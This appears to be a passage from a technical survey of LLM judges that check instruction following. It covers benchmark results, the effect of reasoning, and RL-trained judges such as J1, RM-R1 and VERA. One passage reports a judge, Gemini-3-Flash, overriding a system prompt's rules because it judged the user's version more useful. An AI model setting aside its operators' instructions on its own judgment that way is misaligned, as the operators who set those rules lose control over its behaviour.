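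The second measure is the F1 score on violated constraints, which falls when a judge reports breaches that aren't there or misses real ones. Precision is the share of reported breaches that are real, and recall is the share of real breaches that the judge reports. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a response set contains 16 breaches and a judge reports 10, of which 8 are real, its precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62.

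### How far judges are from people

Gemini-3-Pro was the best judge with the checklist, scoring 0.609. People who had not worked on the benchmark's labels scored 0.755. Gemini-3-Pro therefore put roughly 80% of pairs in the right order and people roughly 88%, so people also made mistakes.

Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 of 0.681 on violated constraints, compared with 0.744 for the people. Most open models did much worse, with GLM-4.6 at 0.531, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.496 and Qwen-3-32B at 0.336. Their F1 on followed constraints was much higher, at 0.85 to 0.88 (0.853 for Qwen-3-32B), but that is little better than approving everything. Since 74.6% of the constraints are followed, a judge that did so would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.85.

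Wen and colleagues also ran judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and concluded that the benchmark is approaching saturation. Gemini-3-Flash had the top score, 88.7%. Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable, so there isn't much room for higher scores.

A high LLMBar score doesn't imply careful checking, though. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason at length, got 83.1% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs but only 0.054 on IF-RewardBench without the checklist, barely better than guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 88.1% and 0.288 on the same tests. The likely reason is that LLMBar's violations are larger. Most of its off-instruction responses answer a different question from the one asked, while the worse response in an IF-RewardBench pair may do the task well and miss one constraint out of five.

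### Reasoning on and off, with a checklist and without

For two models, the researchers switched reasoning off and repeated both tests. The figures are Kendall correlations.

| Judge | Task | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | With checklist | 0.422 | 0.284 |
| GLM-4.6 | Without checklist | 0.270 | 0.253 |
| Qwen-3-32B | With checklist | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Without checklist | 0.129 | 0.106 |

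Reasoning helped in all four comparisons, and neither a dislike of long responses nor a change in style preference easily explains the gains here. The only large gain was for GLM-4.6 with the checklist, which put about 7 more pairs in every 100 in the right order when it reasoned. The other three gains were between 1 and 2 pairs in 100, small enough to be noise.

Reasoning therefore helped GLM-4.6 when it only had to detect violations, but nearly all of the benefit disappeared when it had to judge unaided. It may have overlooked some of the requirements and so not checked them, or it may have checked them but based its choice on something else. The test can't settle which explanation is right, because the format also changed from marking one response at a time to comparing two.

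The table also shows that a checklist helped these judges at least as much as thousands of words of reasoning. GLM-4.6 did slightly better with a checklist and no reasoning (0.284) than with reasoning and no checklist (0.270). The gap was much wider for Qwen-3-32B, which scored 0.253 with only the checklist and 0.129 with only reasoning.

QwQ-32B, which was also a judge in this study, had an F1 of 0.455 on violated constraints when it used the checklist. Qwen2.5-32B wasn't tested, but the 72B version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.251 and the 7B version scored 0.151. QwQ-32B therefore seems good at detecting violations for a Qwen model, yet it did much worse than Qwen2.5-32B on BiasBench. This comparison crosses model sizes and benchmarks, but it is what we would expect if long reasoning helps judges detect violations but doesn't help them weigh those violations, or makes them worse at it.

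### When the requirement is hard to find

Most judges did worse without the checklist, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of identifying constraints in a complex instruction. The results by type of instruction make this explanation more specific.

| Judge | Single message: with → without checklist | System prompt: with → without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 → 0.589 | 0.555 → 0.489 |
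| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 → 0.521 | 0.523 → 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 → 0.397 | 0.415 → 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 → 0.359 | 0.409 → 0.189 |

When the instruction was a single message, three of these four judges did about as well or better without the checklist, evidently because they found most of the requirements themselves. The checklist mattered when the requirements were split between a system prompt and the user's message. LLMBar's instructions are all single messages, so missing a requirement probably causes few of strong judges' remaining mistakes there, except where the requirement is implicit, as with the science project that turned out to be a time machine.

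Some of the system-prompt instructions were written to conflict with the user's request. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a holiday and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The labels follow the convention that the system prompt takes priority. GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 both preferred the response that obeyed the user. Over all the instructions from this source, GLM-4.6 had a correlation of −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of −0.474, so each ranked roughly three in four pairs the wrong way round. Gemini-3-Flash had a correlation of only 0.161.

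In a similar case judged by Gemini-3-Flash, the system prompt and the user disagreed about the number of bullet points, the dividers between sections and the use of capitals. In its explanation, the judge correctly listed both sets of rules and identified which response followed each. It then chose the response that obeyed the user, on the grounds that it would be more useful in practice. It thus decided which set of rules applied by arguing from usefulness, the kind of argument described as a risk in the advocacy prediction.

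A requirement can also apply to just part of a response. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of document-writing tasks in which each constraint belongs to one section, so a French paragraph elsewhere doesn't satisfy a request for section 2.1 in French. The judge checks each constraint against that section alone, which they argue is more feasible than searching the whole document. Even so, their judge, Google's Gemma-4-31b, reached an F1 of only 0.73 against human labels.

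### The judge that always says "yes"

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also gives judges an explicit list of constraints, but allows three answers for each: yes, partial or no. The benchmark has 141 instructions and 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, because a stronger model would have followed almost all the constraints. One instruction requires two sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The first sentence complies, but the second breaks the rule with "near", "lone" and "tree".

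Even with a small model writing, human annotators labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". Suppose that a judge answers "yes" every time without reading the response. Its accuracy is

555 / 653 = 0.850.

Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning was the most accurate judge in the study, scoring 0.858, a lead of about five constraints. Eight of the eleven configurations scored below the judge that reads nothing, so accuracy is nearly useless here for measuring whether a judge catches breaches.

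Macro-F1 is more informative because it averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so the 33 partial cases count as much as the 555 satisfied ones. The judge that always outputs "yes" gets an F1 of 2 × 0.850 / 1.850 = 0.919 on "yes" and zero on the other two labels, for a macro-F1 of 0.306. The best real judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637.

Lee and colleagues ran four models with and without reasoning. The last column gives the share of constraints on which a judge changed its answer at least once when asked the same question five times, with the usual randomness in its output.

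| Judge | Accuracy, off → on | Macro-F1, off → on | Changed answers (%), off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.775 → 0.809 | 0.592 → 0.616 | 9.49 → 14.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.821 → 0.828 | 0.607 → 0.637 | 5.72 → 5.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.822 → 0.848 | 0.585 → 0.603 | 2.94 → 14.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.855 → 0.836 | 0.518 → 0.569 | 7.35 → 14.77 |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models. Flash-Lite gained the most, even though its accuracy fell, so the choice of measure affects whether reasoning appears to help. Reasoning probably made Flash-Lite less ready to approve responses, so it gave fewer correct "yes" answers but caught more breaches.

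These gains are small and rest on few cases. If a judge labels about 33 constraints "partial", getting one more of them right raises its F1 on that label by 0.03 and its macro-F1 by 0.01. Gains of 0.02 to 0.05 could therefore come from a handful of constraints. All four gains are in the same direction, but this is only mild support.

The loss of stability is larger. With reasoning on, three of the four judges changed their answer on about one constraint in seven. Each run produces a different chain of reasoning, and on a borderline constraint these chains can lead to different verdicts. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that reasoning made a small Qwen3 model more consistent, because that study changed the prompt or the order of the responses, while this one repeated the same input. When Lee and colleagues did reformat the prompt, with randomness off, reasoning made GPT-5.2 and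 Sonnet slightly steadier and the other two less steady. A single verdict from a reasoning judge is a noisier measurement than it looks, which is one reason some developers take a majority vote over several runs.

The judges struggled most with partly satisfied constraints. Most marked these "yes" more often than "partial", although the prompt told them not to reward fluency, style or overall quality when a response violates a constraint. A polished response that does most of what the user asked could benefit from this leniency, but the study didn't vary polish, so it doesn't show whether polish makes the leniency worse.

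Judges seem to catch blatant violations more easily. To choose a judge for its benchmark, *SEQUOR* (2026) had models write one answer that deliberately satisfied a constraint and another that deliberately violated it, and concluded that models can judge adherence reliably. A deliberate violation is probably more obvious than a stray "e" in an otherwise careful sentence.

### One criterion at a time

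Whether a response meets a constraint such as a word limit has a right answer. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested multimodal judges, which read images as well as text, on softer criteria such as completeness, factual accuracy and expressiveness. Annotators compared two responses to a question about an image, one criterion at a time. For 315 of the 425 prompts, they preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. A judge asked about factual accuracy then has to ignore, for example, that the inaccurate response is livelier.

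The conflict matching rate measures how often a judge gets both criteria right when people preferred one response on the first criterion and the other response on the second. A judge that always picks the same response on both criteria scores 0%, and one that guesses at random on each scores 25%. The tasks are either open-ended, such as describing a picture, or have a checkable answer, such as a maths problem.

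| Judge | Open-ended tasks (%), without → with thinking | Checkable tasks (%), without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.95 → 32.34 | 28.83 → 39.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.36 → 37.33 | 19.22 → 51.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.32 → 40.12 | 48.75 → 53.38 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 35.93 → 33.73 | 47.69 → 47.69 |

Thinking helped both small judges a lot but barely helped the larger ones. The InternVL comparisons are cleaner because they use the same weights with thinking on and off, whereas the Qwen3-VL comparisons use separately trained versions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned to follow criteria, so further thinking adds little and may even amplify their biases.

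Similarly, the gains on LLMBar shrank as the starting score rose. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4.6 has some 360 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Qwen-3-32B, and it gained far more from reasoning on the IF-RewardBench checklist. Even a large model still has plenty to work out when it checks for breaches of explicit constraints, but perhaps not when it decides which of two picture descriptions is more expressive.

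Training on reasoning problems didn't help by itself either. Xiong and colleagues tested three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and charts. All three had become better at reasoning, but on the checkable tasks they were worse than the original at detecting when different criteria favored different responses.

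The researchers also had four judges give verdicts on all the criteria in a single pass instead of one by one. On open-ended tasks, GPT-4o's conflict matching rate fell from 44.91% to 26.35%, little better than chance, while GPT-5's rose from 38.52% to 43.51%. Overall, though, the judges became more likely to favor the same response on every criterion. In seven of eight comparisons, they split their verdicts on a smaller share of the conflicting prompts.

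In one case, a user asks for the age of a man in an image as a single ten-year bracket, along with his hair color and hairstyle. The first response gives one bracket, but adds that his hairstyle suits his "period attire", which isn't in the image. The second spans two brackets and invents nothing. When asked only about factual accuracy, OpenAI's o4-mini caught the invented clothing and preferred the second response. When asked about completeness and accuracy together, it first praised the "period attire" as context. It then let its judgment on one criterion affect the next, deciding that the first response was also more accurate because the second had broken the user's rule about brackets.

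IF-RewardBench and MCJudgeBench both have the judge check every constraint in one pass, so a judge that approves the first four may be more likely to approve the fifth.

### Obeying an instruction and checking for obedience

Several studies have found that reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. It might therefore also make them worse at checking whether a response follows instructions, such as a word limit.

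In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check, 13 of 14 models complied less often when they reasoned first. Llama-3-8B fell furthest, from 75.2% of constraints to 59.0%. Scores dropped much less for models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2% with its reasoning mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

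The researchers read through the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with formats and with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model planned its content but neglected a simple rule, or added an explanation meant to be helpful that broke one. They also measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each word of the prompt as it writes. In a small Qwen model, attention to the words that state the constraints was usually lower after reasoning, and it dropped most where reasoning hurt.

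Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switched reasoning on and off in five Qwen3 models without changing their weights. Reasoning lowered the share of IFEval prompts that the models followed completely by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for constraints that involve counting or coordinating the whole answer, such as its length in words or the frequency of a letter, but fell by 8.5 points for constraints on exact form, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. Four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family showed the same split, although reasoning improved three of them overall and left the fourth level.

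Much of the loss on exact form has to do with writing the answer. Reasoning sometimes makes an answer longer, which leaves more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. A judge doesn't face this problem, because it reads a finished text and outputs a single verdict. It does need to count to check a length limit, and reasoning improves counting.

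Since different studies have used Qwen3 models as writers and as judges, we can compare the two directly.

| Qwen3 model | Own prompts fully followed (%), reasoning off → on | Performance as a judge, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 62.5 → 59.0 | 46.6% → 60.1% on RewardBench Chat Hard |
| 4B | 73.0 → 70.6 | 60.1% → 78.8% on RewardBench Chat Hard |
| 32B | 76.2 → 73.9 | 0.253 → 0.285 on IF-RewardBench with checklist |

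At each size, reasoning made the model slightly worse at following instructions but better at judging whether others had followed them. The two results come from different benchmarks and prompts, and the 32B model's gain as a judge is small. Still, this is good evidence that reasoning's overall harm to instruction following doesn't carry over to judging it.

Self-checking is partly writing and partly judging. Li and colleagues had models reread their own reasoning and answer, then revise the answer if they were dissatisfied. On IFEval, this more than made up for the loss from step-by-step reasoning in some strong models. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 84.3% to 88.3%, above the 85.2% it had scored without reasoning. Some of the weakest models got worse. On ComplexBench, whose instructions combine dependent and nested requirements, 10 of 14 models did worse after checking, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from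 71.1% to 65.2%. The rewriting may be at fault rather than the checking. If the checking is at fault, reasoning judges should be least reliable on instructions with many interlocking requirements. On IF-RewardBench, judges do struggle more with constraints that form a sequence or depend on a condition.

Senthil Kumar estimated how relevant each chain of reasoning was to the constraint at issue. For constraints that need counting or coordination, relevance hardly predicted whether the final answer complied (a correlation of about 0.02). Average relevance was highest in the 39 cases where the model failed with reasoning but passed without it, so those models seem to have considered the rule when writing and broken it anyway. A judge might make a similar mistake by noting that the lift notice has four sentences where the instruction allows two, then choosing it for its warmth. A checklist with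 a computed score prevents this because the score determines which response wins.

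## Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Several groups have tried to train the judge to decide better, instead of leaving the final decision to a score computed from a checklist. They reward the judge whenever its verdict matches the label. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *JudgeLRM* that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way agreed with human labels about as often as DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger.

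A judge can agree with human labels without checking whether responses follow the instructions, because the response that follows them is often also better written. Whether a judge learns to check depends on the training algorithm, the response pairs and their labels.

### How one labelled pair changes the judge

Most of these judges learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first used to train models on maths. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, describe the steps. The judge reads a labelled pair and writes G separate reasoned verdicts on it, which differ because the model samples its words. A short program compares each verdict with the label and assigns a reward R, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The trainer then computes an advantage for each verdict i:

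A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ

Here R̄ is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The update makes the judge more likely to write that text again if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises the judge for drifting too far from its starting model.

Suppose a judge reads the two lift notices and writes four verdicts. Two pick the compliant two-sentence notice, and two pick the longer one. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so σ is also 0.5. The correct verdicts each get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

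Suppose the judge reached one of the two correct verdicts by counting the sentences and finding that the longer notice had too many. In the other, it never mentioned the limit and chose the short notice for its cleaner formatting. Both verdicts get +1. GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token of a text, so the update reinforces the remark about formatting as much as the sentence count.

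Training may correct a judge's reliance on formatting, but only if the training set has enough pairs in which the better-formatted response is the wrong one. On those pairs, a judge that follows formatting picks the wrong response and gets a negative advantage.

Pairs that fool the judge completely teach it nothing. If all four verdicts pick the polished response, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If the judge picks the compliant response with probability p, the chance that a group contains both verdicts is

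1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If the judge gets a pair right 5% of the time, about a third of groups of 8 contain both correct and incorrect verdicts, compared with 81% of groups of 32. At 1%, the figures are 8% and 28%. When only one verdict in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. A rare correct verdict therefore has a large effect, whatever reasons the judge gave for it.

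Position bias causes the same problem. A judge that always picks the first response is always right in one order and always wrong in the other, so it learns nothing from either group of verdicts. J4R's training samples 16 verdicts in each order, then adds an advantage computed over all 32 to one computed within each order. For the judge that always picks the first response, the advantage over all 32 is +1 when the first response is better and −1 when it isn't. On JudgeBench, this training raised agreement between the two orders from 68.9% to 81.1%, while ordinary GRPO on the same pairs reached 73.4%.

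Xu and colleagues present this as a general way to make a model ignore irrelevant changes to its input, including changes of style. J4R groups only the two orders of a pair, but in principle a trainer could also group plain and polished versions of the same pair.

### What each design trains on

The main designs differ more in their training pairs and judging criteria than in their algorithm. In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge writes its own scoring guide, or rubric, before it compares the responses. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) first uses a few hundred examples to teach a model to reason about verdicts, then trains it on human preferences. EvalPlanner, which Whitehouse and colleagues used as the main baseline for J1, plans an evaluation and then carries it out.

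| Judge | Training pairs | Criteria | Is instruction adherence included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | 100,000 pairs scored by GPT-4 | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail | Not by name |
| J1 | 17,000 everyday prompts, 5,000 maths problems | Written by the judge | Yes, through the pairs |
| EvalPlanner | Same as J1 | Planned by the judge | Yes, through the pairs |
| RM-R1 | General preferences, code, maths | Weighted rubric written by the judge | Only if the rubric or label reflects it |
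| Think-J | One of two human preference sets | Not fixed | Only if the label reflects it |
| J4R | About 10,000 maths and logic pairs | Correctness of the answer | No |

JudgeLRM's prompt tells the judge to avoid bias from order, length and style, but the reward doesn't enforce this. The judge scores both responses from 1 to 10. It gets 2 points for ranking them in the same order as GPT-4 and loses 1.5 otherwise. It can get another point for matching GPT-4's scores, and 0.2 if the gap between its two scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. When GPT-4 gives the higher score to a polished response that breaks the instruction, JudgeLRM therefore gets the most reward by scoring that response higher too, and by the same margin.

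One of the paper's examples shows how little a typical pair can teach a judge about checking instructions. The user asks for study notes and key points on the history of the USA. The first response twice mentions the country's "long and storied history", while the second is a numbered list of dates and amendments. JudgeLRM prefers the list because it is specific. The list is also much closer to what the user asked for, so a judge that favors detail would earn the same reward as one that checks the instruction.

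By contrast, the losing responses in J1's everyday pairs answer an altered instruction. They may be fluent and detailed, so a judge has more reason to compare them with the original request. In the maths pairs, the losing response reaches a wrong answer. The judge receives a reward of 1 or 0, and in one variant it receives 1 only if its verdict is correct in both orders of the two responses.

EvalPlanner trains on the same pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes good reasoned verdicts more likely relative to bad ones, using verdicts collected in advance rather than new ones sampled as the judge changes. Comparing EvalPlanner with J1 therefore helps separate the effect of the pairs from that of GRPO.

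RM-R1 first decides whether a task is chat or needs step-by-step deduction, as maths and code do. For deduction tasks, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its own answer. For chat, which includes most ordinary requests, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion and explains its choices. Before reinforcement learning, RM-R1 is trained to imitate about 8,700 reasoning traces written by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

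The researchers asked those stronger models to justify the label. In one version of Think-J, a separate critic model is also given a verdict and writes reasoning that leads to it. Its reasoning for wrong verdicts serves as bad examples. Both judges may therefore learn from reasoning written to support a predetermined verdict. That reasoning may be sound, but this is an odd way to teach a judge to examine the evidence before deciding.

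The judges also differ in whether longer reasoning helps them. Giving JudgeLRM a small bonus for reasoning that exceeded 120 tokens lowered its F1 score on human-labelled pairs from 75.1% to 71.3%. Think-J has no such bonus because its developers found that longer reasoning didn't necessarily improve accuracy. But RM-R1 improved steadily as its token limit rose from 512 to 8,192. These results are compatible because a low limit can stop a judge before it finishes a useful check, while a bonus for length rewards it for writing more even when it has nothing left to check.

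### Did training improve adherence?

J1 and EvalPlanner have the clearest before-and-after results. Whitehouse and colleagues tested both on two sets of response pairs that test instruction-following. One set comes from the IFEval part of the PPE benchmark and is scored by accuracy with each pair shown in a single order. The other is FollowBenchEval, whose 205 pairs have instructions with several constraints, such as a one-sentence summary of under 15 words that contains the word "stuff". A FollowBenchEval pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

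| Judge | PPE IFEval (%) | FollowBenchEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.8 | 30.2 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| J1 8B | 54.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.3 | 52.2 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| J1 70B | 67.3 | 69.3 |

Both J1 models improved by 17 or 18 points on FollowBenchEval, but by only 1.2 and 5.0 points on PPE IFEval. Part of the difference is probably due to the scoring, because a judge can raise its position-consistent accuracy just by changing its verdict less often when the order of the responses is swapped. On PPE's full set of checkable tasks, EvalPlanner 8B had lower single-order accuracy than its base Llama model (53.0% against 54.7%), but its position-consistent accuracy was 7 points higher. Some of the gain on FollowBenchEval may therefore come from more consistent verdicts rather than better checking.

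Most of the improvement on FollowBenchEval also came without GRPO. EvalPlanner 70B scored 13 points higher than its base model, and J1 70B scored only 4 points (8 pairs) higher than EvalPlanner. At 8 billion parameters, J1's lead was 6 pairs.

J1's own tests suggest that gaps of this size could be noise. When the researchers added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, J1 8B's score on FollowBenchEval fell from 48.3% to 42.0%, a difference of 13 pairs. But the standard advantage formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The two runs therefore had the same training signal, unless some outputs received a third reward value or the implementation departed from the formula.

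Reinforcement learning helped J1 70B less on PPE IFEval, where it gained 5.0 points, than on PPE's maths pairs, where it gained 12.9. A majority vote over 32 verdicts raised its maths score by another 2 points but left its IFEval score unchanged. J1's 67.3% on IFEval is only slightly better than the 66.0% of a 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek reward model that outputs a score without reasoning, although that model trained on ten times as many pairs. J1 led the same model by 13 points in maths.

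### Large gains on Chat Hard

RM-R1 and Think-J both report results on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs.

| Judge | Base model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Think-J, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0 | 83.2 |
| Think-J, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| Think-J, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 70.2 |
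| Think-J, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 44.7 | 74.3 |
| Think-J, HH-RLHF | Llama-3-8B | 44.7 | 71.7 |

Think-J trains judges on two sets of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF. Every judge improved, and the two smaller base models improved most, but the gains didn't always come from reinforcement learning. The judges first learn to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 707 difficult pairs, and that step alone raised Qwen2.5-7B from 56.9% to 75.2%. Further training on HelpSteer2 added 3.4 points, while training on HH-RLHF lowered the score by 5.0.

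In RM-R1's comparison, reinforcement learning was added first and seemed to matter more. On its own, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 74.3% to 81.5%. Having the judge write rubrics and sort tasks by type added about one point, and imitating stronger models added another 0.5 points. In both projects, the kind of training added first brought most of the gain and the next added little, so the two may teach much the same thing.

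Reinforcement learning alone also lowered RM-R1's score on ordinary chat pairs from 95.8% to 92.5%. We would expect this drop if the training made the judge give less weight to polish, since the more polished response is usually better in ordinary chat but usually worse in Chat Hard. The full recipe brought the ordinary chat score back up to 95.3% and kept the gain on Chat Hard, so a general bias against polish can't explain the whole gain. It could still explain part of it, because the shorter response is so often the right choice on LLMBar.

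### Close to chance on IF-RewardBench

The gains look much less impressive on pairs of responses that differ mainly in compliance. Wen and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter judges, RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model RRM-32B, on IF-RewardBench without the checklist. The figures are Kendall correlations, where 0 means random ranking.

| Judge | Single message | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
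| RM-R1-32B | 0.114 | −0.032 | 0.052 |
| RRM-32B | 0.144 | 0.004 | 0.072 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 0.153 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.280 | 0.107 | 0.178 |

The average also includes longer conversations. RM-R1 and RRM ranked roughly 53% or 54% of pairs correctly, compared with 59% for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model not trained specifically to judge. They also did worse than Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model a quarter of their size that outputs a score without writing any reasoning. Wen and colleagues conclude that dedicated reward models generalise poorly.

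RM-R1 and RRM were also far behind QwQ-32B on single messages, so conflicts between system prompts and users are not the main cause. RM-R1 also reasoned at enough length to check responses. Xu and colleagues found that its 32B version wrote about 1,800 tokens per pair on JudgeBench, nearly seven times as many as J4R.

The RM-R1 model that did so poorly here scored 90.9% on RewardBench, higher than GPT-4o. A developer who chose a judge by its RewardBench score could therefore pick one that is poor at detecting a single missed constraint. Llama-3.3-70B had the same gap between LLMBar and IF-RewardBench in the previous section, so judge training isn't the only possible cause, but it evidently didn't close the gap.

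### What training can do without reasoning

In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) report large gains on LLMBar for judges that don't reason. VERA and its baselines are Qwen3 models that output a verdict as a single token, and none of them is trained with GRPO. Their results therefore show how much a judge can learn from labelled verdicts alone.

The first baseline learns from about 100,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4, taken from the same collection that JudgeLRM uses. The second starts from the first and adds DPO training on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. VERA also starts from the first baseline and learns from Arena votes, but it focuses on verdicts that appear unreliable based on the model's internals.

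To find them, the researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it outputs a verdict. For each possible verdict c, they average the activations h over correct and incorrect cases and take the difference:

v_c = mean(h | verdict c, correct) − mean(h | verdict c, incorrect).

The closer a new case's activations are to the direction v_c, the more reliable its verdict is likely to be. Training then most strongly discourages wrong verdicts with low estimated reliability. It also repeats cases where the estimate was badly off, such as a wrong verdict that had looked reliable.

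RewardBench 2's Precise IF subset is a second test of instruction-following. It has 160 instructions with constraints that a program can check. The judge picks the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | LLMBar adversarial (%), 8B / 14B | Precise IF (%), 8B / 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels | 56.06 / 54.95 | 30.84 / 30.26 |
| GPT-4 labels, then DPO | 59.63 / 57.05 | 31.01 / 30.28 |
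| VERA | 64.95 / 70.18 | 35.00 / 34.84 |

VERA's 13-point lead on LLMBar at 14B is much larger than the variation between training runs. The lead shows that how a judge learns from its mistakes matters as well as the labels, since the DPO baseline also learned from Arena votes. On Precise IF, VERA led by only six or seven instructions out of 160. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9% on the same subset, though researchers didn't score it in exactly the same way.

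VERA's training also made its judges much worse at recognising when a refusal was the better response. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions fell from about 81% to 50% at 8B and 57% at 14B. Refusals tend to be short, so VERA's gain on LLMBar probably isn't just a new preference for short answers.

Even the 14B VERA judge scored below the four reasoning models compared earlier on LLMBar, which got between 77% and 83% without special training as judges. Some of those models are much larger, but the Qwen3-30B reasoning model activates only about 3 billion parameters per token. Training a judge on verdicts alone is probably a poor substitute for letting it reason about this kind of pair.

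The activations may still contain information that the verdict doesn't reflect. Xu and colleagues measured how well different signals separated the 8B baseline's correct verdicts on LLMBar from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's stated confidence scored 0.466. A reliability direction learned from other data scored 0.565, but one learned from LLMBar pairs scored 0.745. The last score is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the results, but it still suggests that the model represents something about these mistakes before it makes them.

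### Why the gains carry over weakly

The strongest evidence suggests that a judge's resistance depends on its training pairs. J1 and EvalPlanner learned from pairs that included responses to the wrong instruction, and both 70B judges improved on both tests of adherence, even though one used GRPO and the other DPO. J4R learned only from maths and logic. When it started from a model already trained as a judge, its accuracy on helpfulness and safety comparisons fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, and it got slightly worse at judging long answers to open questions. When it started from an ordinary Qwen model, it improved on both.

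Older judges in Huang and colleagues' comparison with Think-J support the same explanation. Self-Taught Evaluator, a 70B judge from 2024, had the highest Chat Hard score, 85.1%. It learned by imitating its own successful reasoning rather than through GRPO, and J1's altered-instruction pairs follow the method developed for it. OffsetBias, an 8B Llama judge trained on data designed to counter common biases, scored 80.3%, while the Think-J judge built on an 8B Llama scored 74.3%. These judges differ in size and amount of training data, so this isn't a controlled test, but pairs built to separate compliance from polish seem to help with or without reinforcement learning.

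Training pairs made by altering instructions may help less with exact constraints. An altered instruction usually produces a response to a different request, which a judge can spot without counting words or looking for a forbidden comma. That would explain why J1 gained little on PPE IFEval. VERA's results show the same contrast between LLMBar and Precise IF, although its training pairs weren't built this way.

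#### When the labels favor polish

Labels that favor polish could do harm out of proportion to their number. When the more polished response also follows the instruction, a judge earns the same reward whether it checks the instruction or prefers polish. It can learn which to rely on only from pairs where the more polished response breaks the instruction. If annotators chose the polished response in a share e of those pairs, a judge that checks perfectly matches the labels on a share 1 − e of them, and a judge that follows polish matches on a share e. Training therefore favors polish if e is above one half.

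For example, suppose that polish and compliance conflict in 5% of a training set and that annotators chose the polished response in 60% of those cases. Only 3% of all labels are wrong, which would be excellent for preference data, but the reward still trains the judge to prefer polish whenever the two conflict.

Some results fit this explanation. Think-J's Qwen2.5-7B judge scored 8 points lower on Chat Hard after training on HH-RLHF than after training on HelpSteer2. CompassJudger-32B, which trained on about two million examples, agreed with human preferences on another test more often than the untrained Qwen2.5-32B (80.7% vs. 59.6%), but scored lower on Chat Hard (65.6% vs. 74.0%). GPT-4's labels are also a doubtful guide for JudgeLRM, since GPT-4 with a basic prompt got only 73.1% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right.

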